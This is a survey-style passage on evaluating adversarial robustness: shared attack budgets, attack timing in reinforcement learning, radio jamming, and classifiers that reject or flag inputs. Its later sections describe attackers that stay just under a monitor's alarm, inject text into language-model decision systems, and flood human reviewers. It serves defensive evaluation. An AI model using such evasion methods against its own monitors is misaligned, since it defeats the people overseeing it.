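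The best way to divide a shared budget is again to attack the inputs whose cost falls below a threshold. Every flip adds one error, so the attacker starts with the lowest-cost input and works upward until the budget runs out. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that this is a fractional knapsack problem, in which the last item chosen may be taken in part. In the example, the first eight flips leave 9 units, which is nine-tenths of the cost of the last input. If the attacker can attack that input 90% of the time, there would be 9.9 errors on average and accuracy would fall to 1%. With thousands of inputs, the fraction makes almost no difference to accuracy.

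Ho-Nguyen and Wright also use a formula that connects the shared budget to the break-even rule. For $p = 1$, where $d_i^*$ is the minimum cost of input $i$, the largest possible error rate is

$$\min_{t > 0}\Big\{\varepsilon t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\; 1 - t\,d_i^*)\Big\}$$

Here $t$ is an exchange rate between errors and cost. An input adds to the sum only if it costs less than $1/t$, so $1/t$ serves as the gain. With an average budget of 4, the minimum is at $t = 1/10$, where the two terms, 0.4 and 0.59, add up to an error rate of 99%. This attacker makes the same choices as one with an unlimited budget who values a success at 10 and is indifferent about the last input. With a total budget of 12, any value of $1/t$ from 4 to 5 gives the minimum, including the gain of 4.5 in the earlier examples.

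An evaluator who has recorded the minimum cost of every input only has to add the costs from smallest to largest and stop when the total reaches the budget. For $p = 2$, the evaluator adds the squares instead.

When some inputs are worth more than others, the attacker looks for the most gain per unit of budget. Suppose the input that takes 10 units to flip is worth 20 and the rest are worth 4.5 each. With a budget of 12 units, flipping the five inputs that need the fewest units would gain 22.5, while flipping the valuable input and one of those five would gain 24.5. The attacker gains more by flipping only those two, yet accuracy is 70% instead of 40%.

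### Tests on public models

Early papers on the Wasserstein threat model used it to design training methods, then tested the models with ordinary per-input attacks. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, were the first to attack public robust models with a shared budget. They attacked leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under the root-mean-square limit, $p = 2$.

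Their attack is a version of projected gradient descent. An ordinary step moves every image by the same amount. The new one moves an image further if its loss responds more strongly to changes. With an $\ell_\infty$ measure of size, the step is

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha\,\frac{\|g_i\|_1}{\Upsilon}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i), \qquad \Upsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \|g_j\|_1^2}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss for image $i$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. If the perturbations together exceed the budget, the attack shrinks them all by the same factor. At $p = \infty$ the scaling disappears and the method becomes the ordinary attack.

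The table shows average accuracy for both kinds of attacker at the same $\varepsilon$. The last three columns differ only in the loss the attacker tries to raise.

| Norm and $\varepsilon$ | Limit per input, AutoAttack | Shared, cross-entropy | Shared, DLR | Shared, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| $\ell_2$, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

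Cross-entropy is the usual training loss. DLR, the difference of logits ratio, compares the score of the correct class with that of the highest-scoring other class. Both losses keep rising after the model has made a mistake, as the image moves deeper into the wrong class. This is harmless when each image has its own budget, but when images share one, an attacker who keeps pushing a misclassified image uses budget needed for other images. ReDLR, the rectified version that Bai and colleagues introduced, equals DLR while the model is right and zero once it is wrong. The gradient is then zero too, so the attack stops using budget on that image. If the shrinking step pulls the image back across the boundary, the loss becomes nonzero again.

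The 79.00% could not have been the true accuracy under a shared budget, because a sharing attacker can always copy the per-input attacker's perturbations. At the same $\varepsilon$, its best attack must therefore bring accuracy to 57.66% or lower. Evaluators can use this bound to check any shared-budget attack, since one that leaves accuracy higher than the per-input attack did is dividing the budget badly.

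Models with nearly equal standard scores could have very different accuracy under a shared budget. Two of the networks scored 51.56% and 51.06% under the per-input limit of 8/255, but 29.66% and 42.91% with the shared budget. Accuracy under a shared budget depends on how much more than $\varepsilon$ the attacker needs to break each remaining input. If the four most robust inputs in the ten-input example needed perturbations of 20 each instead of 5, 6, 8 and 10, accuracy at a limit of 4 per input would still be 40%. With a shared total of 40, though, the attacker could break only one of those four, and accuracy would be 30% instead of 10%.

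Bai and colleagues also derived a quick estimate of accuracy under attack from the size of the gradients. For 100 images on one small network, it took about half a second, compared with 197 seconds for AutoAttack. The estimate assumes that the loss rises linearly with the budget. At the usual budget of 8/255, this assumption fails for some networks, and the intended lower bound came out above the accuracy that AutoAttack measured. The estimate is therefore useful for small budgets but can't replace an attack at 8/255.

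### A stronger attack

The 2023 attack makes a single perturbation for each image and shrinks them all together, so it can leave some images with more perturbation than is needed to cause an error and others with slightly too little. The method in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) first looks for the nearest error for each image, much as a minimum-norm attack does, and then chooses which of those errors to cause within the shared budget.

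The search follows a path towards each of the most likely wrong classes in steps of $\varepsilon/4$. When the model's prediction changes, the search repeatedly halves the last step to find a point just past the decision boundary. A linear program then divides the budget among the errors found. For one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 84.59%, the results at 8/255 were as follows.

| Limit | Attack | Accuracy |
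|---|---|---|
| Per input | AutoAttack | 55.54% |
| Root-mean-square | 2023 attack | 46.71% |
| Root-mean-square | 2023 attack's perturbations, trimmed and with the budget divided again | 31.42% |
| Root-mean-square | New search | 25.19% |
| Average | New search | 12.89% |

Le and colleagues achieved more than two-thirds of the improvement over the 2023 attack without the new search. They ran the old attack at $\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$, trimmed its perturbations to just past the boundary, and chose the best ones within the shared budget. The average accuracies reported in 2023 were therefore too high, perhaps by a lot. The new search reduced average accuracy to 29.52% across ten CIFAR-10 models under the root-mean-square limit. It also gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 models tested, which included four for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet.

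The new search was less dominant when the limit was on the plain average. On one ImageNet network it reduced accuracy to 1.30%, while the perturbations from the 2023 attack reduced it to zero. This may be because the search takes at most 16 steps, so it never looks further than $4\varepsilon$ from the original image. Errors beyond that distance matter more when an attacker can concentrate its budget more freely.

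Le and colleagues also warn against ranking models by their worst-case loss. They prove that a model that makes no errors within the budget can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than one that misclassifies nearly every input. Among trained CIFAR-10 networks, one was more accurate than another under the average, root-mean-square and per-input limits, but had a higher loss under all three. An attack may use this loss to find errors, but the evaluator should count the errors.

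### Training against a sharing attacker

Training is harder with a shared budget because the right perturbation for one image depends on all the others. Developers normally train on small batches, and one batch isn't enough to work out how much of the budget should go to the rest of the data. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate this amount from a random tenth of the training set and give each batch a budget in proportion to its gradients. They used this method to train five RobustBench models for up to 20 more rounds on the original CIFAR-10 images.

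| Model's original developers | Accuracy with limit per input | Change | Accuracy with shared budget | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang et al. (2019) | 59.99% | +2.95 | 50.53% | +7.54 |
| Chen and Lee (2024) | 62.12% | +1.98 | 53.42% | +9.66 |
| Gowal et al. (2020) | 63.39% | −3.05 | 52.14% | +1.15 |
| Cui et al. (2023) | 68.71% | −2.21 | 58.02% | +4.86 |
| Wang et al. (2023) | 69.19% | −1.43 | 55.93% | +3.79 |

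All five models improved against the shared budget. The first two, which were trained only on the original training images, also improved against the per-input limit. The other three, which were trained on much larger data sets, did slightly worse against that limit. Clean accuracy fell for every model, by 1.0 to 3.6 points.

These gains may be partly specific to the attack. Bai and colleagues trained and tested with 20-step versions of the 2023 method, which Le and colleagues have since shown to miss many errors. A model can learn to resist a particular attack without an equal increase in the smallest perturbation needed to cause an error.

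### Choosing the moments

A budget can also cover multiple moments in time. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. At each step, it observes its surroundings and acts. An attacker who can alter the observations chooses at every step whether to attack, so an episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible attack schedules.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, formulated the problem as

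$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\; R(s_1 + b_1\delta_1, \ldots, s_L + b_L\delta_L) \quad \text{subject to} \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$$

where $R$ is the agent's expected total reward, $s_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $b_t$ is 1 if the attacker perturbs it. The shared budget is $\Gamma$, the number of steps the attacker may attack. Their reason for limiting it is that an attacker who alters every observation is easier to detect.

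Sorting by cost doesn't solve this problem. An attack at one step changes what the agent sees and does afterwards, so a later step has no fixed price or value. Lin and colleagues use a shortcut based on how much the agent cares about its next action:

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(s_t, a) - \min_a \pi(s_t, a)$$

Here $\pi(s_t, a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$. When $c(s_t)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$, the attacker perturbs the observation so that the agent takes the action it would otherwise be least likely to take. In the game Pong, $c$ is small while the ball is far from the agent's paddle, since no move matters much. It is large when the ball is about to arrive, and one altered frame can then make the agent miss.

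They tested this on agents playing five Atari games. Attacking about 25% of the steps, on average, reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking every step. An evaluator who limited the attacker to a quarter of the steps, and spread those attacks evenly or at random, could badly underestimate the damage. But the rule only approximates the best schedule. The threshold $\beta$ controls how often the attacker strikes but doesn't enforce a particular $\Gamma$, and an attacker who sets $\beta$ too low may use up the budget before the critical moments.

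Later work kept the formulation and changed the method for choosing the steps. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), which attacks driving policies, also caps the number of attacked steps at $\Gamma$. Like most such attacks, it separately limits the size of each perturbation, so the attacker can save steps for later but can't combine several small perturbations into a large one.

### When a perturbation helps the victim

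In image classification, an attacker loses nothing by attacking every image if perturbations don't use up a budget. In sequential tasks, attacking every step can leave the attacker worse off, even without a budget. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) compares attackers that must perturb the agent's observation at every step with attackers that may leave it unchanged.

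They prove that always disturbing the agent can be the wrong choice. In their example, an agent crosses a grid on which one square ends the game with a reward of +1 and another ends it with −1. The best and worst routes share a stretch where the agent has to move right. An attacker who pushes the agent away from its preferred action there also pushes it off the route to the bad square. A better attacker would do nothing until the routes separate.

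Qiaoben and colleagues give a second example, in which an attacker who can choose only when to attack, and not which wrong action follows, misses the worst outcome. An attacker who can steer the agent towards a particular action does better. Their method first trains a separate agent to earn as little reward as possible in the same environment, and then perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim behaves like that agent. In Ant, a simulated walking task, this reduced the average reward from 5,861 to −841, whereas an attack that only pushed the victim away from its usual actions reduced it to 1,648.

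This attacker can attack any number of steps, so the result doesn't show how well a small budget would do. But it means that testing timing alone can underestimate the attacker. Lin and colleagues found that an attacker needs 25% of steps to match their own attack at every step, and stronger every-step attacks now exist.

### Jamming a controller

The newest work on timing, *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), studies an attacker who jams the radio link between a controller and a machine. During jamming, the machine keeps following the last command it received. A jammer that transmits at constant power uses energy in proportion to the time it spends jamming, so a battery gives it one energy budget for the whole attack.

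Haroon and colleagues simulated a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, and a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. They tested each system with four controllers. One sent a command at every time step (0.04 or 0.05 seconds), and three had learned to send commands less often. The attacker was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for destabilising the system and a penalty for jamming. They compared it with a periodic jammer, which ignores what the system is doing, and a greedy one, which jams whenever the next time step would take the system further from balance.

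| Machine and controller | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, command every tick | 1.40 s (3% crashed) | 1.08 s (87% crashed) | 1.14 s |
| Cart, least frequent commands allowed | 0.61 s | 0.91 s | 0.40 s |
| Drone, command every tick | 1.99 s | 2.07 s (58% crashed) | 0.76 s |
| Drone, fairly frequent learned commands | 0.60 s | 1.56 s | 1.07 s |

The table gives the average jamming time in the runs that ended in a crash. Where it gives no percentage, every run crashed. The learned attacker crashed all 12 combinations of machine and controller every time, but it didn't always need the least jamming. On two of the drone's controllers, the periodic jammer, whose rhythm happened to match the timing of the commands, needed about half as much.

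Haroon and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of ticks an attacker must jam. Let $V$ measure how far the machine is from balance, starting at $V_0$, with a crash possible only at $V_{\text{crit}}$ or above. In a simplified linear model, one jammed tick can multiply $V$ by at most $G^2$, and every unjammed interval reduces it. A crash therefore needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\log G}$$

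jammed ticks. The bound was 9 ticks for the pendulum, but a single block of jamming that began at once needed 30 to crash it in 95% of runs. A defender can compute the bound without running an attack, though it will usually be far below what an attacker needs.

The same reasoning suggests that an attacker should jam in one continuous block, since every gap lets the controller recover. The learned attacker did so on the pendulum and the cart when the controller sent a command every tick, and it gained almost nothing from timing compared with the greedy jammer. Waiting helped when the controller left gaps between commands. In one run with the cart, the attacker stayed idle for about a quarter of a second while the pole drifted, then jammed until the pole fell. Timing also helped with the drone, which can fail by tilting, drifting sideways or leaving its height range. The attacker split its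 jamming of the drone into an average of 1.8 blocks.

An attacker can time its jamming well even with an imperfect view of the machine. When Haroon and colleagues hid the drone's speed from the attacker, or added noise larger than the usual starting disturbance, the attacker still crashed the drone every time and needed less jamming than either rival. But these were simulations, and the attacker trained against controllers that didn't adapt to it.

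### When a shared budget is realistic

A shared budget makes sense when the attacker can move a resource from one target to another, such as battery power, working hours, computing time or a fixed sum of money. Concealment often can't be transferred this way. If a person looks at each picture separately, leaving one picture unaltered doesn't make a large change to another any harder to see, so an average limit on pixel changes is a poor model of someone trying to hide alterations from a viewer. An average limit fits better if the defender monitors only totals, such as the number of unusual observations in an hour.

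A limit on money may also restrict the attacker less than it seems, because the proceeds of one attack can fund the next. Suppose the attacker in the ten-input example starts with only 1 unit and collects 4.5 immediately after each success. It has 4.5 after the first flip and 7 after the second, and it can go on to flip all five inputs that are worth attacking. Its choices depend on the break-even cost and hardly at all on its starting budget. A shared budget does restrict attackers who aren't motivated by money, and those who have to pay for many attacks before earning anything.

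The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows how much of the budget each input takes to flip before using any of it, but payments and messages usually arrive one at a time. If the ten inputs arrive with the hardest to flip first, an attacker with 12 units who flips every input it can will use 10 on the first and 2 on a later one, which leaves accuracy at 70%. An attacker who has learned from experience to skip inputs that take more than 4 units will flip five and bring accuracy down to 40%. An evaluator who sorts the whole test set by the units required therefore gives the attacker exact knowledge of something it may know only roughly.

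Raising the budget also stops helping the attacker once the budget is large enough. In the example, a total budget of 41 is enough to flip everything. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) gives a small numerical case in which an attacker with a limit on average cost misleads an agent about which of two environments it is in. The agent's loss rises with the budget and reaches its maximum at a budget of 0.711.

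The Wasserstein model is also useful when there is no attacker. Bai and colleagues relate it to how a model will perform on new data, which may differ a little from the test set on most inputs and a lot on some. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) applies it to networks that trade to offset financial risk, and spreads a single budget for changes across many possible paths of market prices. In both cases, the budget represents the evaluator's uncertainty about the data.

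Real attackers can face several limits at once. Suppose the ten-input attacker has 40 units to share but can't spend more than 5 on any one input without being noticed. It flips the six inputs that cost between 1 and 5, for a total of 17, and accuracy is 30%. It can't use the other 23 units. If each success is also worth only 4.5, the attacker leaves out the input that costs 5, and accuracy is 40%. When all inputs are worth the same, the attacker's threshold is the lowest of the limit per input, the gain per success, and the cost at which the shared budget runs out. An evaluator who can show that one of these is clearly the lowest doesn't need precise figures for the other two.

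## Testing systems that can reject or flag inputs

The classifiers discussed so far had to classify every input, but many real systems can reject or flag some inputs instead. For example, a bank can hold a suspicious payment, and a website can send a doubtful post to a moderator. An attacker must then cause an error on an input that the system accepts, and may lose something if the system flags the attempt, so the strongest attack is often no longer the best one for the attacker.

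### How detection changes the attack

Suppose an attacker can choose among three strengths. A stronger perturbation is more likely to fool the classifier, with probability $p$, but also more likely to set off a detector, with probability $q$. The two events are independent and the perturbation itself costs nothing. An undetected success is worth $G = 10$. A detected attack earns nothing and costs a penalty $D$, whether or not it fooled the classifier. The expected net gain is

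$$p(1-q)G - qD$$

| Strength | Fools classifier | Detected | Undetected success | Net gain, penalty 5 | Penalty 20 | Penalty 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 5% | 28.5% | 2.60 | 1.85 | −0.15 |
| Middle | 70% | 30% | 49% | 3.40 | −1.10 | −13.10 |
| Full | 90% | 70% | 27% | −0.80 | −11.30 | −39.30 |

The attacker chooses the middle strength when the penalty is below 8.2, chooses the weakest when it is between 8.2 and 57, and doesn't attack when it is higher. Full strength is the worst of the three for the attacker even with no penalty, because the detector stops most of the full-strength attacks that would otherwise succeed.

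An evaluator who tested only full strength would report an undetected success rate of 27% and miss the 49% at middle strength. To get a figure that holds whatever the penalty, the evaluator has to test every strength and report the highest rate of undetected success. The evaluator can predict the lower rate of 28.5% only with evidence that the penalty is above 8.2. The penalty may well be smaller, for example if a website only closes the offending account and the attacker loses no more than the small cost of a new one.

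A penalty for being detected pushes the attacker towards weaker attacks here, because the detector catches strong attacks more often, whereas a penalty for failing can have the opposite effect.

### Counting the errors that get through

Many classifiers report a confidence with each answer, and the simplest way to reject inputs is to refuse any answer below a confidence threshold $\tau$. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to score such a system. The evaluator first sets the threshold using clean data alone, so that the system rejects at most 1% of the clean inputs it would have classified correctly. The attacks play no part in this choice. The evaluator then attacks the system and counts every error that passes the threshold, whether or not a perturbation caused it:

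$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{n : f(x') \ne y_n \text{ and } c(x') \ge \tau \text{ for some } x' \in B_n\}}{\#\{n : c(x') \ge \tau \text{ for some } x' \in B_n\}}$$

Here $\#$ means "the number of", $B_n$ is the set of all versions of test input $n$ within the budget $\varepsilon$, including the unperturbed input, and $c(x')$ is the model's confidence in its answer on $x'$. The numerator counts the test inputs with at least one version in $B_n$ that the system accepts and answers wrongly. The denominator counts the test inputs with at least one version in $B_n$ that the system accepts, whether its answer is right or wrong. With a threshold of zero, the system accepts everything, so the formula gives the ordinary robust error.

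Suppose the system accepts some version of eight inputs out of ten, and the attacker can get an accepted error on four of them. The score is 4/8, or 50%. If the system also rejected every version of one of the four inputs it would have got right, the score would worsen to 4/7, or 57%. A system therefore can't improve its score by rejecting inputs it would have got right.

Some researchers start from inputs the model classifies correctly and measure how often an attacker can change the answer without being rejected. This leaves out inputs the model gets wrong without any perturbation. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Stutz and colleagues measured an error rate of 47.6% this way and 62.7% with their formula, which includes those mistakes. The 15.1-point gap is close to the model's 15.5% error rate on the clean images it accepted.

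An attack on a system that rejects low-confidence inputs has to cause errors with high confidence. An ordinary attack may stop at a low-confidence error, which the system rejects, even when a high-confidence one was available. Stutz and colleagues instead looked for the perturbation that made the model most confident in any wrong class. They used seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and kept the highest-confidence error found for each image.

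Keeping the worst result for each image made a large difference to their own defence, which trains a model to become less confident as a perturbation grows. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the defence's error was 23.6% under the best single attack and 39.1% in the worst case per image. For an adversarially trained model, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. An evaluator relying on one attack would therefore have concluded that the new defence cut the error by more than half, when the reduction under the full set of attacks was 30%.

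### A later test of the same defence

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, designed stronger attacks and found that the defence no longer had even that advantage over adversarial training on SVHN or CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. Its error was 54.7% on SVHN, against 53.9% for adversarial training with a confidence threshold, and 72.3% on CIFAR-10, against 50.0%. These numbers aren't strictly comparable with the 2020 ones, because Chen and colleagues let each model reject 5% of the clean images it would have got right, used a slightly larger budget, and counted every rejection of a clean image as an error. The defence kept an advantage on handwritten digits when the perturbations were larger than those in training. Its error there was 24.5%, while the adversarially trained models failed on every image.

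Chen and colleagues also objected that earlier measures count any rejection of a perturbed input as a success for the defender, however tiny the perturbation. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to step in. In a test on handwritten digits, the 2020 defence rejected only 1.82% of clean images, but for 99.3% of the clean images it would reject some version perturbed by no more than 0.02, a twentieth of the maximum perturbation allowed in that test.

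Their alternative treats rejection as an error for small perturbations and as acceptable for large ones. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the dividing line:

$$R(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \alpha\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) \ne y\} \;\vee\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\Big]$$

The symbol $\bot$ stands for a rejection, and $\vee$ takes the larger of the two terms. The first term is 1 if some perturbation up to $\alpha\varepsilon$ produces a wrong answer or a rejection. The second is 1 if some perturbation up to the full budget $\varepsilon$ produces a wrong answer that the model doesn't reject. At $\alpha = 0$, a rejection counts as an error only on clean inputs. At $\alpha = 1$, it counts as an error anywhere within the budget, so the formula gives the standard robust error. An evaluator can plot the error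 over the whole range of $\alpha$ and let users decide which rejections matter.

On CIFAR-10, a very small change in $\alpha$ was enough to separate the defences.

| Defence | Error at $\alpha = 0$ | Error at $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Defence of Stutz and colleagues | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial training with a consistency check | 43.3% | 43.3% |

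Chen and colleagues' own defence, the consistency check, runs a short attack on each incoming image and rejects the image if a change of about 1.4/255 is enough to alter the model's answer. It had the best scores, but its inventors also designed the attacks that tested it. The 2020 defence had also been tested with attacks designed by its inventors.

### The price of rejecting ordinary inputs

A system that rejects everything never makes an accepted error, so a robustness score for a system with rejection means little without its results on clean inputs. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, proposed adding the two together:

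$$R = R_{\text{nat}} + \lambda R_{\text{adv}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong or rejects. The adversarial error $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of inputs on which an attacker can make the model err without rejecting the input. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much $R_{\text{adv}}$ matters relative to $R_{\text{nat}}$, and it should depend partly on how often attacks occur.

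Their baseline rejects any input that lies within a chosen distance, the margin, of the decision boundary. The idea is that most clean inputs lie far from the boundary of a robust model, while most adversarial examples have only just crossed it. The system estimates the distance by attacking each input, and it rejects the input if a perturbation within the margin changes the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, with the attacker limited to perturbations of at most 8/255, the results were as follows.

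| Margin | Clean: correct | Clean: rejected | Clean: wrong | Accepted errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

The best row depends heavily on the weight $\lambda$. Rejecting nothing is best below about 0.65, and the widest of the three margins is best above about 0.75. The natural error counts a rejection as equal to a mistake. If a rejection is less than about 53% as bad as a mistake, the 4/255 margin is worth having even when nobody attacks, because it removes so many ordinary errors.

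Laidlaw and Feizi proved that the margin's effect on both errors follows from how far inputs lie from the boundary. An attacker has to cross the boundary and then go further by more than the margin, so the adversarial error at budget $\varepsilon$ with margin $\gamma$ is at most the ordinary robust error at $\varepsilon - \gamma$. For the ten invented inputs and a budget of 4, this gives:

| Margin | Clean inputs wrong or rejected | Accepted errors under attack, at most |
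|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 20% |
| 3.5 | 50% | 10% |

For an attacker who weighs costs, the margin acts much like an added cost for each attacked input. A margin of 1.5 raises the cost of an accepted error by at least 1.5 on each input that the model classifies correctly.

Both tables show the errors moving in opposite directions. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that, under certain conditions, enlarging the rejection region always raises the natural error and lowers the adversarial error. The proof assumes two classes, a fixed decision boundary, and a distribution of perturbed inputs that stays the same when the region grows. It also assumes that the new region contains all of the old one and extends further on both sides of the boundary.

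By definition, a rejection always counts against the model in the first error and never in the second, and the model gets no credit for rejecting a clean input it would have got wrong.

The assumption about perturbed inputs is the hardest to accept when the attacker can choose, because it means the attacker keeps sending the same perturbed inputs after the system starts rejecting some of them. A real attacker may perturb them a little more instead. If every attack can reach past the new edge of the rejection region, the adversarial error doesn't fall at all, but the defender still rejects more clean inputs.

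The theorem also doesn't cover changes to the classifier itself. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network to classify and reject at the same time. On handwritten digits, this more than halved the adversarial error without increasing the natural error. Al Makdah and colleagues leave open whether moving the boundary and the rejection region together could improve the trade-off.

An experiment on handwritten digits shows why a confidence threshold is a poor summary of how much a system rejects. For one classifier, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 expanded the rejection region from nothing to only a tenth of the input space, and raising it from 0.95 to 1 expanded the region to the whole space. For another classifier, trained to respond more smoothly to changes in the image, the region grew almost evenly as the threshold rose. Evaluators comparing two systems should match their rejection rates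 on clean inputs, because systems with equal thresholds can reject very different amounts.

In some settings, a classifier can't be robust unless it can reject inputs. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move a network's internal representation of an input any distance, but only in random directions. A classifier that must always answer has to divide the whole space among its classes, so in any very large ball, at least one class fills no more than half the volume. From almost any input of that class, the attacker has a nearly 50% chance of getting a direction that leads to a different answer at some distance.

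A classifier that can reject inputs can leave most of the representation space without a class. The one Balcan and colleagues study gives an input the class of a training example within a set distance, and rejects the input if there is no such example. If the classes are far apart and the representation has many dimensions, moving an input in a random direction will almost never bring it close to an example of the wrong class. Shortening the distance makes errors even rarer but causes more rejections. This result is a strong reason to allow rejection, but only when the attacker can't choose the direction.

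### Staying just under the alarm

An attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay below it. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured how much this helps in a system that decides when to service machines. A model uses sensor readings to estimate how many cycles of use an engine has left. A language model then chooses between immediate maintenance, an inspection and no action. The attacker can alter the sensor readings within a fixed limit.

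The monitor compares each estimate of an engine's remaining life with the recent estimates it accepted for that engine. Remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use. If an estimate breaks this rule by more than a set tolerance, the monitor passes the decision to a person.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested it and other defences on simulated jet engines from a NASA data set. The table gives the share of healthy readings on which the attacker could cause needless maintenance.

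| Defence | Clean readings flagged | Fixed attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | – | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Alarm for uncertain estimates | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Alarm for unusual sensor readings | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| ConfGuard's monitor | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The alarm for unusual readings stopped the fixed attack completely and flagged fewer clean readings than ConfGuard's monitor, so an evaluator who ran only these tests would have chosen it. But its score measures how unusual the readings look, which does not limit the error in the estimate. Half of the undetected attacks moved the estimate by more than 54 cycles. ConfGuard's threshold applies to the estimate itself, so it limits how far an attacker can move the estimate in a single step without raising the alarm.

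That protection weakened against a persistent attacker. When such an attacker stayed below the threshold throughout, the monitor did not flag the attack on any engine before the first harmful decision, and 63.8% of healthy readings ended in a false alarm. This attacker was idealised, so a real one might do less well. Detection still slowed the attacker, who needed at least four readings to bring a healthy engine to a false alarm, where one would otherwise have been enough. Attackers who ignored the monitor were all caught before they did any harm.

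A stricter threshold helps less than one might expect. Arunkumar and colleagues priced each referral at $45, the cost of half an hour of a maintenance planner's time, and varied the share of clean readings that the monitor was allowed to flag. The monitor in the next table uses a history of five readings instead of the 30 used above.

| Allowed share flagged | Actual share flagged | Added cost per clean decision | Healthy readings a persistent attacker can turn into false alarms |
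|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | $1.33 | 86.8% |
| 10% | 6.4% | $2.90 | 84.0% |
| 20% | 16.5% | $7.44 | 77.5% |

Making the alarm more sensitive, from the first row to the last, costs another $6.11 on every clean decision and lowers the attacker's reach by 9.3 percentage points. Changing what the monitor compares estimates with lowered the reach more. Lengthening the history from five readings to 30 reduced it from 86.8% to 63.8%. Comparing each estimate with the last human inspection reduced it to 48.0% with inspections every 25 cycles and to 65.5% with inspections every 50.

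### Flooding the reviewers

An attacker may also want the system to reject inputs, either to disrupt it or to use up reviewers' time. A wider margin makes rejections easier to cause. With a margin of 1.5, the invented input that costs 4 to flip costs at least 5.5 to turn into an accepted error, but only 2.5 to turn into a rejection. An evaluator should therefore record two minimum costs for each input, one for an accepted error and one for a rejection.

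*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured both outcomes for seven "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each. The tasks included routing complaints and judging whether a leaked password was real. The attacker could add text to the material under review to try to get one particular wrong answer. The system accepted any answer with a probability of at least 0.85 and sent the rest to a person.

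| Model | Confident decisions that an attacker could change and still get past review |
|---|---|
| JEV 1.13, JEV 1.14, strands-2B, clef | 0.3% to 4.9% |
| decider-4b, gpt-6-luna | about 20% |
| GLiNER2.5 | nearly 90% |

The threshold worked well for four of the models but hardly at all for GLiNER2.5. Even the good results may be too optimistic, because the attack stopped as soon as the model gave the intended answer and didn't try to raise the model's confidence in it. Stutz and colleagues found that an attacker must raise that confidence to get past a threshold.

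High confidence before the attack was not always a sign that a decision would withstand it. On gpt-6-luna, attacks succeeded on 89% of the model's least confident decisions and 84% of its most confident ones. On JEV, the success rate fell from 62% for the least confident decisions to 21% for the most confident.

Attacks that failed to produce the answer the attacker wanted still created work for reviewers. Depending on the model, they pushed 66% to 91% of the attacked confident decisions below the 0.85 threshold. These percentages are presumably of the decisions on which the attack failed, since almost no attacks failed on GLiNER2.5. As Birur and colleagues note, a higher threshold reduces the number of wrong answers that get through but lets an attacker create a longer review queue.

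Arunkumar and colleagues found the same weakness in their maintenance system. An attacker who wanted only to trigger the monitor made it refer 96.1% of decisions to a person. Each referral cost $45, so the average cost was about $43 per decision, while the automated system did almost nothing useful.

The attacker's gain from this depends on what happens to the referred cases. For this reason, *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on approving AI agents for use in companies, argues that a referral rate alone can't settle whether a system is acceptable. Most evaluations in effect assume that reviewers have unlimited time and are always right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) drops the first assumption and models experts who can become overloaded and return their verdicts late.

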